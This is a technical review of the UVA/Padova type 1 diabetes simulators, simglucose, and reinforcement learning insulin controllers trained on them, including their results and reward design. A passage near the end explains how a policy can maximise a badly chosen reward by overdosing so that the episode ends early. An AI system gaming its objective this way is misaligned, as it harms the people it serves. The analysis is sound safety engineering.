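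The developers had no comparable data for people with type 1 diabetes, so they kept the covariance matrix from healthy adults and changed some of the averages, as Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues (2014) explain in *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator*. They assumed that people with type 1 make more glucose at rest, and that children are more sensitive to insulin than adults and adolescents less so. The differences among simulated children with diabetes therefore come largely from differences among healthy adults. Researchers only later tested the cohort against people with type 1.

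*In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development* (Balmus, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls patients of this kind synthetic. A synthetic patient is plausible but does not represent a specific person, unlike a digital twin, which researchers fit to one real person and keep updating with that person's data.

The full 2008 cohort has 100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children. The table gives the mean for each group, with the range in brackets.

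| 2008 cohort | Adults | Adolescents | Children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight (kg) | 79.7 (52.3–118.7) | 54.7 (37.0–88.7) | 39.8 (27.6–60.7) |
| Daily insulin (units) | 47.2 (21.3–98.4) | 53.1 (22.6–141.5) | 34.6 (17.6–56.1) |
| Carbohydrate covered by one unit (g) | 10.5 (4.6–21.1) | 9.3 (3.2–19.9) | 14.0 (8.0–25.5) |

The last row gives the carbohydrate ratio, by which one simulated adult needs 2.4 units for a 50 g meal and another needs 10.9. A single fixed dosing rule would therefore be dangerous for part of the cohort. The developers calculated the ratio from the largest bolus that would not push glucose more than 5% below its fasting level after a 50 g meal. They calculated daily insulin for a diet of 200 g of carbohydrate a day, even for a child weighing 28 kg, which probably makes the children's figures too high.

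### What the FDA accepted in 2008

The developers submitted the simulator to the FDA and asked to use it instead of animal trials in their own closed-loop research. The agency agreed, and in January 2008 the simulator was documented in a master file, a technical dossier that reviewers can consult when they assess an application. In April the FDA granted the team an investigational device exemption, which allows researchers to test an unapproved device in people. Kovatchev and colleagues report that the application's evidence for the algorithm's safety and effectiveness came entirely from simulation.

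This saved time, and it also had a scientific rationale. An animal study uses few animals, while a simulation can include hundreds of patients with very different responses to insulin and test each one under extreme conditions.

In April 2008, the FDA gave the team permission to begin a human trial based on good simulated results, but it did not accept simulation in place of human trials. Kovatchev and colleagues warned that good performance in simulation doesn't guarantee good performance in people, and called simulation a prerequisite for clinical trials rather than a substitute.

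The FDA's acceptance of the simulator didn't cover any particular controller. A company can't cite that acceptance as evidence that its own algorithm is safe, and the FDA still has to review a controller before anyone can sell it.

The FDA's acceptance applied to the software that the developers submitted. A new program written from the published equations may contain mistakes, use different simulated patients or leave out the original sensor model. Acceptance of the original does not show that the new program is correct.

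Dalla Man and colleagues report that the FDA accepted both the 2008 and the 2013 versions for single-meal scenarios only. They warn that although users can simulate several meals in a row, the results would not be realistic because each patient's parameters never change. Researchers who train a reinforcement learning policy on days or weeks of simulated time are therefore using the model outside the conditions for which the FDA accepted it.

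In 2009, Kovatchev and colleagues wrote that it was premature to claim FDA approval for the simulator, and that "acceptance for certain types of preclinical experiments" was the correct description. The phrase "FDA-approved" spread anyway. Esponera and Cinà (2025), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction*, apply it both to simglucose, an open-source rewrite that appeared about a decade after the FDA's decision, and to its 30 simulated patients. More accurately, simglucose reimplements a simulator that the FDA accepted in place of certain animal trials.

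### The 2013 version: what happens when glucose is low

The 2008 model was weakest at low glucose. In people with type 1 diabetes, experiments had shown that insulin can act more strongly once glucose falls below a certain level. The 2013 version adds this effect to the uptake equation:

Uid = [Vm0 + Vmx · X · (1 + r1 · risk)] · Gt / (Km0 + Gt).

The risk term is adapted from Kovatchev's risk function. It is zero when glucose is at or above the patient's basal level, increases as glucose falls to 60 mg/dL, and stays constant below that. The parameter r1 sets the size of the effect.

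The 2013 version also adds glucagon. Its simulated secretion increases when glucose is low or falling, and after a delay the liver releases more glucose:

EGP = kp1 − kp2 · Gp − kp3 · XL + ξ · XH.

Here XH is the delayed glucagon signal and ξ is the strength of the liver's response. Of the two additions, stronger insulin action makes a glucose low deeper, while glucagon helps glucose recover. Because the glucagon response fades over years of diabetes, the developers gave each simulated patient an age at diagnosis and weakened the response in those who had been diabetic longer. The new version can also simulate glucagon delivered by a pump, so researchers can use it to test dual-hormone systems.

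Dalla Man and colleagues also rebuilt the cohort. Random draws had sometimes produced physiologically implausible patients, so the team added rules to exclude them. For example, a patient's glucose had to settle above 300 mg/dL without insulin, and the combination of parameters could not be too unusual. The team also lowered average basal glucose from about 140 to 120 mg/dL to match the targets in recent closed-loop trials.

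They also changed how they calculated the carbohydrate ratio, to bring it closer to clinical practice, and reduced the assumed diet for children to 135 g of carbohydrate a day. The average simulated child's weight fell from 40 kg to 30 kg, and the daily insulin requirement fell from roughly 0.87 units per kilogram to 0.55. One unit of insulin covered 23.6 g of carbohydrate instead of 14.0 g. Results for the simulated children therefore depend heavily on which version of the simulator a study used.

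### The 2017 version: a day instead of a meal

In the 2008 and 2013 versions, the same meal produces the same glucose curve at breakfast, lunch and dinner, according to the 2026 review *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes*. Real people's insulin sensitivity changes during the day. *The UVA/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator* (Visentin, Schiavon and colleagues, 2018) introduced a version, usually called the 2017 version, that includes these changes.

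Visentin had worked out the method in the 2016 thesis, using data from 20 people with type 1 diabetes who ate identical 50 g meals at breakfast, lunch and dinner. On average, their insulin sensitivity was lowest at breakfast, but it varied so much from person to person that the difference was not statistically significant. Visentin sorted them into seven daily patterns. The most common, with low sensitivity at breakfast and lunch and high sensitivity at dinner, occurred in six people, and two patterns occurred in only one person each.

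Each simulated patient is randomly assigned one of these patterns, in the same proportions as in the 20 people. During a low period, sensitivity averages 40% of its high value. It also varies randomly from day to day, with a standard deviation of 20%. A bolus that suits dinner can therefore be far too small for breakfast. These patients are a much harder test than the fixed patients of 2008, though 20 people is a small sample for estimating how common each pattern is.

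The 2017 version also includes the dawn phenomenon, an early-morning rise in glucose when the liver makes more of it. Visentin and colleagues added newer models of sensor error and fast-acting insulin, and extended the simulator's range from one meal to one day. Esponera and Cinà report that the FDA accepted this version and the first two.

Researchers without the 2017 version sometimes add daily variation themselves. In *Dynamic Rule-Based Algorithm to Tune Insulin-on-Board Constraints*, both insulin sensitivities, Vmx and kp3, follow a 24-hour wave:

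q(t) = q0 · [1 + 0.3 · sin(2πt/1440 + φ)],

where q0 is the patient's usual value, t is the time in minutes and φ is a random starting point. Sensitivity then rises and falls by 30%. This is better than no variation, but a smooth wave with a random starting point doesn't reproduce the patterns that Visentin found.

### simglucose

Most reinforcement learning researchers use simglucose, which Xie (2018) released as *A Type-1 Diabetes simulator implemented in Python for Reinforcement Learning purpose*. It implements the 2008 version and has 30 patients: 10 adults, 10 adolescents and 10 children. It connects directly to standard reinforcement learning software, and users can write their own controllers, meal schedules and rewards. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control* (2020) used simglucose so that others could reproduce the experiments. According to *Offline Reinforcement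 Learning for Safer Blood Glucose Control* (2022), the simulated sensor gives a reading every three minutes by default, rather than the usual five.

Cost and access partly explain the 2008 model's popularity. Esponera and Cinà chose it because the official MATLAB versions of 2013 and 2017 had no academic licence, but *Physiological Closed-Loop Control (PCLC) Systems* (2019) reports that academic groups could obtain a newer version from a distributor, The Epsilon Group. *Towards the Integration of an Islet-Based Biosensor in Closed-Loop Therapies* used version 3.2 of the commercial software, which has only 33 patients and no daily change in insulin sensitivity.

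simglucose follows 13 quantities: three for food in the stomach and gut, two for glucose in the body, four for insulin under the skin, in plasma and in the liver, three for delayed insulin action, and one for glucose under the skin. None of them represents glucagon. As a version of the 2008 model, simglucose also lacks the stronger insulin action at low glucose, the daily changes in insulin sensitivity and the dawn phenomenon. Its equations have no input for exercise or illness either.

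The missing low-glucose effects matter most for safety. Without glucagon, a simulated low could last longer than a real one, and without the stronger insulin action it could be too shallow. Nobody can tell from the equations alone which error is larger, and the answer probably differs from patient to patient. Esponera and Cinà note that lows in the 2008 version did not fully match those in clinical trials. A policy's simulated time below range is therefore less trustworthy than its time in range, although time below range is the more important figure.

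The default therapy settings for simglucose's 30 patients can also affect a study's results. In *A Principled Framework for Safe Algorithm Updates in Automated Insulin Delivery Systems*, Screven, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran an open-source dosing algorithm on all 30 without announcing meals. The adults were 26 to 68 years old, the adolescents 14 to 19 and the children 9 to 12. The default settings made the algorithm too aggressive for several patients, so the researchers adjusted them until simulated time below 70 mg/dL fell under 4%. For two of the children, aged 9 and 10, they couldn't reach that target without causing much more high glucose. A controller can therefore do badly on the simulated children partly because of the default settings, and a study that tunes the settings first will get better results than one that doesn't.

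Other groups have written their own versions. SmartCGMS, a software framework for simulating glucose devices, reproduces simglucose by setting ξ to zero in the 2013 model. This removes glucagon's effect on the liver, but recovering the 2008 equations exactly would also require setting the risk term to zero. Kwon and colleagues built a simulator that starts from the UVA/Padova equations and adds exercise, parts of a model from Hovorka's group, and patients with type 2 diabetes. Two studies that both name "the UVA/Padova simulator" may therefore have used different equations as well as different patients.

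### Other simulators

The best-known alternative comes from Hovorka's group at Cambridge and has 18 simulated patients. Its developers fitted it to people with type 1 diabetes, so they did not have to extrapolate from healthy volunteers to patients. But they had only glucose and insulin concentrations, without tracer data, and Visentin argues that an error in one parameter could therefore hide an opposite error in another. The FDA has not accepted results from the Cambridge simulator as a substitute for preclinical trials, according to *Physiological Closed-Loop Control (PCLC) Systems*.

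Researchers at Oregon Health & Science University built separate simulated populations for insulin-only and dual-hormone systems and included exercise. A group at McGill University also developed a simulator for testing artificial pancreas algorithms. Testing a policy on one of these after training it on simglucose would show whether it had learned something general about insulin dosing or only how to exploit simglucose's equations.

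## How is a reinforcement learning controller trained on simulated patients?

Training a policy by trial and error usually takes hundreds or thousands of simulated days.

Eleni Daskalaki and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to insulin dosing in 2012, but the simulators of the time limited them to revising the dosing rule once a day. According to *G2P2C* (Hettiarachchi, Malagutti and colleagues, 2024), the 2018 release of the simulator simglucose helped researchers move on to policies that set a dose every few minutes.

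### Dosing as a decision process

Researchers usually write the task as a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical description of a sequence of decisions.

| Part | Meaning in insulin dosing |
|---|---|
| State | Everything about the patient that affects future glucose |
| Action | The dose for the next step, usually five minutes |
| Transition | The simulator's equations, which turn the state and the dose into the next state |
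| Reward | A number that scores the glucose level that follows |
| Discount | A factor γ between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards |

If r(t) is the reward at step t, the policy should maximise the expected value of

r(t) + γ · r(t+1) + γ² · r(t+2) + …

The designer chooses the actions, the reward and the discount. The range of actions determines how much harm one bad choice can do. *Basal Glucose Control in Type 1 Diabetes using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2020) gives the policy five options: no basal insulin, or 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2 times the patient's usual rate. At a usual rate of 1 unit an hour, the largest dose in five minutes is 0.17 units. Doses this small can't cause an overdose quickly, but they are also too small to cover a meal, so something else has to give the boluses.

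Hettiarachchi and colleagues wanted one policy to do both. Their policy outputs a number a between −1 and 1, and a formula converts it into a pump rate:

rate = 5 · e^(4(a − 1)) units per minute.

At a = −1 the rate is 0.1 units an hour, and at a = −0.43 it is 1 unit an hour. At a = 1 it is 5 units a minute, or 25 units in a five-minute step. Because of the exponential, rates between 0.1 and 1 unit an hour take up more than a quarter of the scale, compared with about 0.3% on a linear scale, so the policy can make fine adjustments to basal insulin.

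The reward usually follows the risk index or a similar curve, often with an extra penalty for hypoglycaemia. Its exact shape strongly affects how well the controller performs. When Zhu and colleagues trained the same algorithm on the same simulated adult with four different reward functions, time in range ranged from 75% to 93%.

The discount matters because insulin acts slowly. Zhu and colleagues set it to 0.9, so a reward four hours away, when a bolus may still be lowering glucose, counts for only 0.6% as much as an immediate one. That is probably tolerable for a policy that only changes the basal rate, since it can correct a poor choice five minutes later. Hettiarachchi and colleagues used 0.997 for one of their comparison algorithms, which raises the weight at four hours to 87%. Their own algorithm has no discount and maximises the average reward per step. They found that the simulated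 patients differed so much that each would have needed its own discount.

### Why the latest reading is not enough

Insulin control is a partially observed decision process. simglucose tracks 13 quantities inside each simulated patient, and the controller receives a noisy measurement of one of them, whereas a Markov decision process assumes that the policy has access to the full state.

Two patients with the same glucose reading of 150 mg/dL need different doses if only one of them took a bolus 20 minutes ago, because another dose would add to insulin that is still acting (insulin stacking).

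The usual remedy is to include recent history in the state. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Type 1 Diabetes Blood Glucose Control* (Yamagata, O'Kane and colleagues, 2020) defines the state as the whole history of insulin doses and carbohydrate. Most others use a fixed window. G2P2C receives the last hour of sensor readings and insulin doses, and Zhu's policy receives an hour of glucose, carbohydrate, insulin and glucagon. Both use a recurrent neural network, which processes the readings in order and carries a running summary from each step to the next. Zhu and colleagues compared network types on simulated patients and found that a recurrent network with extra connections reaching two and four steps back did best, while the results of an ordinary network varied most.

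Insulin can act for four or five hours, but the window covers only one. A bolus from two hours ago is outside the window, so the policy has to infer its effect from how glucose is moving. A longer window would help, but it would also give the network more inputs to learn from.

### One round of training

G2P2C builds on proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an actor-critic method. The actor is the policy, and the critic is a second network that estimates how much reward will follow from a given state. After each dose, the program compares what happened with the critic's estimate. The difference, called the dose's advantage, shows whether the dose turned out better or worse than the policy's usual choice.

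In each round, 16 copies of the same simulated patient run in parallel for 256 steps each. This produces 4,096 doses, or about 14 simulated days.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one copy has just eaten an unannounced dinner and its glucose is 190 mg/dL and rising. The actor outputs a bell curve over a, with mean −0.10 and standard deviation 0.15. The program randomly draws a = 0.05 from this curve, so the copy receives 0.56 units of insulin over five minutes. Drawing at random lets the program try new doses.

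The next three rewards are 0.80, 0.84 and 0.89, while the average reward in training so far is 0.90. Relative to that average, they add up to −0.17. The critic's estimate for the state after those three steps is 0.05, so the return is −0.17 + 0.05 = −0.12. (Real returns cover many more steps, because a dose barely acts within 15 minutes.) Before the dose, the critic's estimate was −0.30. The advantage is therefore

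−0.12 − (−0.30) = +0.18.

Glucose stayed high, but less so than the critic's estimate implied, so the program makes this dose more likely in similar states. PPO limits the size of this change. With the setting used in G2P2C, making the dose more than 1.1 times as likely as before brings no further benefit in training. If only the mean of the bell curve moves, it can rise from −0.10 to about −0.085, which increases the typical dose from 0.31 to 0.33 units. Hettiarachchi and colleagues chose PPO partly because of this limit, since a sudden large change in a dosing policy could be dangerous.

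PPO makes up to five passes over the 4,096 doses, stopping early if the new policy drifts too far from the old one. It then discards those doses and collects another 14 days of data with the new policy.

G2P2C adds two steps to each training round. First, its networks learn to predict the next glucose value. Second, once the typical prediction error is below 15 mg/dL, the program uses these predictions to plan. From each recorded state, it simulates 50 possible half-hour futures, finds the best one and shifts the policy towards that future's first dose. A dose takes longer than half an hour to reach its peak effect, so the planning still depends on the critic to estimate what happens afterwards.

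### Adjusting the basal rate

Zhu and colleagues used Q-learning, which works without a separate actor. It estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward from giving dose a in state s and then always choosing the best dose. The policy simply gives the dose with the highest estimate. After each step, the program moves the estimate towards

r + γ · max Q(s′, a′),

where s′ is the next state and the maximum is over all the doses available there. If the reward is 1 and the best estimate in the next state is 7, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 7 = 7.3. Because the program has to compare every possible dose, this method suits a short list of options better than a continuous range.

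Taking the maximum also biases the estimates upward, because the highest of several noisy estimates is often too high. Double Q-learning reduces this bias by using one network to choose the dose and another to estimate its value.

The study used 10 simulated adults and 10 simulated adolescents from the 2013 version of the UVA/Padova simulator, which can simulate glucagon. They ate about 300 g of carbohydrate a day. A standard calculator set the meal boluses using carbohydrate estimates that were between 30% too low and 10% too high. The policy controlled only the basal rate, except in the dual-hormone version, where it could also give small doses of glucagon. The study compared the policy with a pump that stops basal insulin when glucose is low.

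| Time in range over 90 simulated days | Pump with suspension | Learned policy, insulin alone | Learned policy, insulin and glucagon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 simulated adults | 77.6% | 80.9% | 85.6% |
| 10 simulated adolescents | 55.5% | 65.9% | 78.8% |

In the simulated adults, time with glucose below 70 mg/dL fell from 2.9% with the comparison pump to 2.1% with the learned policy using insulin alone and 1.9% when it also used glucagon. But the comparison pump could stop insulin and not increase it, so some of the improvement probably came from automatic increases in insulin, which a PID or MPC controller would also provide. For the simulated adolescents, adding glucagon helped more than replacing the comparison pump with the learned policy.

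### Choosing the meal bolus

Other researchers keep basal insulin under a conventional rule and train a policy only for boluses. Yamagata and colleagues did this with a model-based method, in which the program learns to forecast glucose and then plans with the forecast. It plans the same way as MPC, but an MPC controller for insulin usually uses a physiological model with a few parameters, while Yamagata's program trains a general-purpose network on each patient's data and keeps updating it.

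The program trains five forecasting networks and uses them to compare six bolus sizes, including no bolus, over the next four hours. It calculates the risk of each network's forecast separately and then averages the risks, which makes it cautious when the networks disagree. If one network forecasts 60 mg/dL after a bolus and another forecasts 160, the average forecast is 110, which has a risk close to zero on Kovatchev's scale. But the risks of the two forecasts are 13.6 and 4.3, which average 9.0, so the program tends to avoid that bolus. For one simulated adult, this method completed whole days without an extreme glucose value much earlier in training than a version that averaged the forecasts first.

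Yamagata and colleagues tested the method on nine simulated patients in simglucose, with all meals announced. They counted a day as completed if glucose stayed between 20 and 600 mg/dL. Averaged over the nine patients, the model-based policy completed 76% of days after 200 days of training, while a Q-learning policy completed 48% after 1,000 days. A standard basal-bolus rule completed 82% with no training.

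Results varied widely around the average. The model-based policy completed every test day for five simulated patients and none for one of the adolescents. The researchers traced its failures to the four-hour forecast. The policy gave too much insulin after an evening meal because the resulting low came in the early morning, after the forecast ended. The simulated patients also couldn't eat to correct a low, so the test was harsher than real life in that respect.

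In *An automatic deep reinforcement learning bolus calculator for automated insulin delivery systems*, Ahmad, Beneyto and colleagues (2024) trained a bolus policy for unannounced meals. When a separate algorithm detects a meal from the sensor readings, the policy chooses one of 15 bolus sizes without any information about the amount of carbohydrate. Each simulated patient has 24 small Q-learning networks, one for each combination of three meals (breakfast, lunch and dinner) and eight pre-meal glucose ranges. The inputs summarise the previous four hours of glucose but leave out past insulin doses. A fixed rule then reduces some boluses to allow for insulin on board.

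They compared three systems over 14 days in 67 simulated adults, all with the same conventional controller for basal insulin.

| Median result in simulation | Time in range | Lowest glucose reading |
|---|---|---|
| Standard calculator, meals announced with carbohydrate errors | 76.2% | 67 mg/dL |
| Learned bolus, meals announced without carbohydrate amounts | 75.7% | 72 mg/dL |
| Learned bolus, meals not announced | 71.2% | 43 mg/dL |

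Omitting the meal announcement lowered the result by 4.5 points in these simulated patients, but omitting the carbohydrate amount made almost no difference. The detector usually took 30 to 40 minutes to recognise a meal, so the insulin came late. It detected about 95% of simulated lunches and dinners but only 58% of breakfasts and 8% of snacks. False alarms around dinner led to eight episodes of hypoglycaemia.

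The result for carbohydrate amounts may be too optimistic. The amount in each type of meal varied within a range of only 20 g (breakfast was always 30–50 g), and the ranges for the three main meals were the same in training and testing. A policy could therefore do well by learning the usual size of each meal, which would not help with someone who eats 20 g for lunch one day and 120 g the next.

Ahmad and colleagues found that with unannounced meals, the median simulated patient's lowest glucose reading in two weeks was 43 mg/dL, far below the threshold of 54 for clinically serious lows. These results don't support their argument that the higher peaks after unannounced meals removed the risk of severe hypoglycaemia.

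### Controlling all the insulin

G2P2C sets the whole insulin dose every five minutes, without meal announcements. Hettiarachchi and colleagues trained a separate policy for each of 10 adults and 10 adolescents in simglucose, leaving out the children because of limited computing resources. They tested each policy on 1,500 simulated days, with meals containing 40, 80 and 60 g of carbohydrate. If glucose left the range of 39 to 600 mg/dL, the simulation stopped and the day counted as a failure.

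| Simulated result | Adults: time in range | Adults: failed days | Adolescents: time in range | Adolescents: failed days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basal-bolus rule with exact carbohydrate amounts | 71.0% | 0.4% | 71.4% | 0.0% |
| PPO | 69.1% | 2.8% | 63.7% | 4.9% |
| Soft actor-critic | 61.8% | 59.5% | 65.6% | 82.1% |
| G2P2C | 72.7% | 1.6% | 64.3% | 1.5% |

G2P2C achieved slightly more time in range for the simulated adults than a rule that was given the exact carbohydrate amount 20 minutes before each meal, but seven points less for the simulated adolescents. It earned a significantly higher total reward than plain PPO in 18 of the 20 simulated patients, and its results varied less once the planning step started.

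The failures are more serious. A failure rate of 1.6% means about one simulated adult day in 62 ended with glucose at a life-threatening level. Someone using such a controller at home would reach that level roughly every two months. The simple basal-bolus rule failed about a quarter as often in the same simulated adults.

Soft actor-critic also learns continuous doses, but it reuses old experience, which PPO discards, and rewards the policy for varying its choices. Here it failed on most simulated days. It still had the highest time in range of the learned policies in the simulated adolescents, which shows that time in range can be misleading when simulations stop at a failure. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control* reported no failures with the same method in 2020, but according to Hettiarachchi and colleagues, it counted only simulated glucose values of 5 mg/dL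 or less as failures.

A trained policy also takes little computation to run. MPC solves an optimisation problem at every step, while a trained network only calculates its output, as Ikemoto, Maruyama and Hashimoto (2026) point out in *Application of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Event-Triggered Control for Networked Artificial Pancreas*. They save more energy by calculating a new dose only when glucose has changed by more than a set amount. In their simulations, this reduced wireless communication while maintaining glucose control.

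Neural networks output doses without reasons, a problem that *Interpretable Language Model for Closed-Loop Type 1 Diabetes Control* (Sarkar, 2026) tries to solve with a language model. A policy similar to G2P2C first controls glucose in simulated patients, which produces a large set of examples. A program describes each situation in text, including the current glucose, its trend and the insulin on board. Two open language models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, then learn to reproduce the policy's doses, and each also writes a reason for its dose. Fixed rules check every dose before it reaches the pump.

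The language models learn by imitating examples rather than by trial and error. A small error changes the patient's glucose and can lead to situations the examples don't cover, where further errors are more likely. The original policy supplies doses but no reasons, so even a plausible explanation from a language model may have little to do with how it arrived at the dose.

Sarkar reports 73.5% of time in range for LLaMA in simulated adults, slightly above G2P2C's 72.7%. But the figures for PPO and the basal-bolus rule match those that Hettiarachchi and colleagues had already published. The whole row for LLaMA in simulated adolescents is also identical to their results for G2P2C, including the standard deviations. Two separate controllers would be very unlikely to produce the same row by chance, so these figures aren't independent evidence that a language model controls glucose as well as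 G2P2C.

### Revising the settings once a day

A policy can also adjust the settings of a standard formula that calculates each dose. Panagiotou, Brigato and colleagues (2025), in *Personalised Insulin Adjustment with Reinforcement Learning*, developed such an adviser, ABBA, from Daskalaki's early work. It is for people who inject insulin and measure glucose with finger-prick tests, so it isn't automated insulin delivery.

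ABBA revises the long-acting basal dose once a day. After each main meal it also revises the carbohydrate ratio for that meal, along with a factor that scales the bolus. Each revision is a percentage change. If the policy's output is −0.1 and the ratio is 10 g per unit, the new ratio is

10 + 0.5 × (−0.1) × 10 = 9.5 g per unit,

and the bolus for a 60 g meal rises from 6.0 to 6.3 units. No setting can fall below half its starting value or rise above twice that value.

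ABBA is an actor-critic method like PPO, but much smaller. The part that sets the basal dose has only four weights, which multiply four numbers that summarize recent glucose highs and lows. It can therefore learn from a few months of data, and a doctor can plot how its advice changes with glucose.

Panagiotou and colleagues tested ABBA for 90 days on 101 simulated adults with type 1 diabetes and 101 with type 2. Those with type 1 spent 80.1% of the time in range with ABBA and 70.6% with a standard adviser. They spent 0.9% of the time below 70 mg/dL with ABBA and 4.4% with the standard adviser. ABBA's lead in time in range grew from 2.4 percentage points in the first four simulated weeks to 13.0 in the last four. The simulated adults with type 2 spent 80.1% of the time in range with ABBA and 68.3% with the standard adviser.

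The test conditions suited a system that adapts. The starting settings were wrong by up to 10%, and insulin sensitivity fell by half early every morning. ABBA could learn this regular morning drop, but the standard adviser could not. The simulated patients also followed every recommendation, which real patients often don't.

### From an average patient to one person

The amount of simulated time these policies need varies widely.

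| Study | Simulated time used for training |
|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | 1,500 days on an average patient, then 30 days on each individual |
| Yamagata and colleagues | 200 days per patient (1,000 for Q-learning) |
| Hettiarachchi and colleagues | About 2,780 days per patient (7.6 years) |
| Ahmad and colleagues | 1,500 days of random boluses per patient, before the main training |
| Panagiotou and colleagues | 14 days of data collection, then learning throughout the 90-day test |

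A computer can run several simulated patients at once, but a real person would have to live through all of the training time. G2P2C's 800,000 five-minute steps would take one person 7.6 years. Hettiarachchi and colleagues call learning from scratch in people practically infeasible. Random dosing would also be dangerous, because the 1,500 days in Ahmad's study cover as many as 4,500 main meals.

Zhu and colleagues therefore trained the controller in two stages. They first trained a population policy on the simulator's average adult or average adolescent. They then copied the network for each simulated patient and continued training for 30 days with that patient's data. They found that the network's early layers had learned general patterns, such as stopping insulin when glucose is falling towards a low, so the second stage can adjust only the later layers. To learn faster from little data,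 the program more often replays the steps it predicted worst. A simple rule also stops basal insulin when glucose is below 80 mg/dL during the second stage.

They suggest that the 30 days of personal training could take place in a clinical setting. That is far more realistic than several years, but the policy would still make 8,640 dosing decisions while it was changing. In the study, these 30 days were simulated too. Learning from a person's existing glucose and insulin records would avoid experimenting with new doses.

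Another approach is to vary the simulated patients at random during training, so that one policy learns to treat many kinds of people. Ikemoto and colleagues describe this technique, called domain randomisation, as a way to narrow the gap between simulation and reality. However, a policy that must be safe for the most insulin-sensitive patient may give too little insulin to everyone else.

Training one policy per patient can also fail. Ahmad and colleagues started with 68 simulated patients and removed one because the program never found an acceptable policy for that patient. In a clinic, a patient like this would need a different controller, and someone would have to notice the failure before the policy gave any insulin.

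## How are controllers trained to avoid hypoglycaemia?

Researchers train a policy to avoid low glucose in four main ways. They penalise lows more than highs, add a large penalty when an episode ends at a dangerous glucose level, limit the expected amount of low glucose, and limit the size of each dose. These methods work mostly by making the policy give less insulin, so they can also leave glucose too high.

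### Penalising lows more than highs

Kovatchev's risk function gives almost the same penalty at 70 mg/dL as at 180. Many reinforcement learning studies instead use a version by Magni, Raimondo and colleagues (2007), in *Model Predictive Control of Type 1 Diabetes*, who changed the coefficients to suit the evaluation of controllers. They required a risk of 25 at both 70 and 280 mg/dL, and equal risks at 50 and 400. With the coefficients in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Safer Blood Glucose Control*, which meet both conditions, the function is

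risk(G) = 10 · {3.5506 · [(ln G)^0.8353 − 3.7932]}².

The reward is the negative of a risk calculated from blood glucose. At 70 mg/dL, the natural logarithm of glucose is 4.248, which becomes 3.348 when raised to the power 0.8353. Subtracting 3.7932 and multiplying by 3.5506 gives −1.581. The risk is ten times the square of this, or 25.0, so the reward is −25.0.

| Glucose (mg/dL) | 50 | 70 | 180 | 250 |
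|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kovatchev risk | 22.5 | 7.8 | 7.7 | 22.4 |
| Magni risk | 56.3 | 25.0 | 3.5 | 17.6 |

The Magni scale penalises a reading of 70 mg/dL seven times as heavily as a reading of 180. The glucose level with the lowest penalty also rises, from 112.5 mg/dL to about 139, so a policy earns the most reward by keeping glucose about 26 mg/dL higher.

The published coefficients for the Magni risk vary. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control* gives the first as 3.35506, which is probably a misprint and would make the risk at 70 mg/dL 22.3 instead of the intended 25. *Model Predictive Control of glucose concentration in subjects with type 1 diabetes*, published by the same group a year after the original paper, uses a different set that puts the lowest risk at 126 mg/dL and more than doubles the penalty at 180 mg/dL. "Magni risk" can therefore refer to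 two noticeably different rewards.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control* also tested rewards based on time in range and on distance from a target, but the Magni reward led to less hypoglycaemia in simulated patients. Across 30 simulated patients, the paper's policy had a median time below 70 mg/dL of 0.73%, compared with 1.98% for a PID controller. Median time above 180 mg/dL was 26.2% with the policy and 24.7% with PID. That is roughly 18 fewer minutes a day with low glucose and 21 more with high glucose. The PID controller had been tuned to minimise the same risk, so the reward alone doesn't explain the difference.

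*End-to-end Offline Reinforcement Learning for Glycemia Control* (2023) compared several rewards by adding up each one over a patient's day and checking how closely the total followed time in range and time below range. The Magni reward was one of the two that followed them least closely. A likely reason is that a few extreme readings dominate the total, since one reading of 50 mg/dL adds as large a penalty as 16 readings of 180 mg/dL.

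A reward that only counts readings in range avoids this problem, but it doesn't increase when glucose falls from 350 to 250 mg/dL, since both are above the range. In the same study, policies trained with this reward sometimes failed to lower glucose after meals.

A policy can also learn to avoid lows from a symmetric reward. *Challenging common bolus advisor for self-monitoring type-I diabetes patients using Reinforcement Learning* (Logé, Le Pennec and Amadou-Boubacar, 2020) used a reward centred on 112.5 mg/dL to train bolus rules for three simulated adults. The learned rules gave less insulin at dinner than a tuned standard formula, because too much at dinner caused lows at night. In two of the adults, time below 70 mg/dL fell from 7% and 8% to zero. Time above 180 mg/dL fell from 19% to 16% in the first but rose from 39% to 45% in the second. The third had no lows with either the learned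 rule or the formula. All three ate the same meals at the same times every day, which made the night-time lows unusually easy to predict.

### Why a policy may end an episode early

A simulated episode usually stops when glucose reaches an extreme level. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control* sets the limits at 10 and 1,000 mg/dL. The Magni reward is negative at every step, so ending the episode prevents further penalties.

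Suppose that early in training, a policy leaves a simulated patient's glucose near 400 mg/dL, where the risk is about 56. With a discount of 0.99, losing 56 at every future step adds up to

56 / (1 − 0.99) = 5,600.

A massive overdose would end the episode instead. If that takes 30 steps with an average risk of 80, the loss is

80 × (1 − 0.99³⁰) / (1 − 0.99) ≈ 2,080.

The overdose scores about 3,500 points better, although it would kill a real person. A policy can therefore maximise a badly chosen reward in a simulator while its patients do worse.

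The usual solution is to subtract a large penalty when an episode ends this way. In this example, about 4,800 would be enough, after allowing for the discount over 30 steps. The study used 100,000, which is larger than any future loss the policy could avoid by ending the episode. The Magni risk at 10 mg/dL is 402, so even a patient who stayed there forever would lose only 402 / 0.01 = 40,200 after discounting.

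How large the penalty must be depends on the discount and the risk function. Without a discount, a controller could earn a higher total reward by ending the episode with an overdose than by controlling glucose well. An average risk of 7 over ten days of five-minute steps adds up to 20,160, while the overdose adds only 30 × 80 = 2,400. *Hybrid Control Policy for Artificial Pancreas via Ensemble Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compared the Kovatchev and Magni rewards and rescaled the penalty for each.

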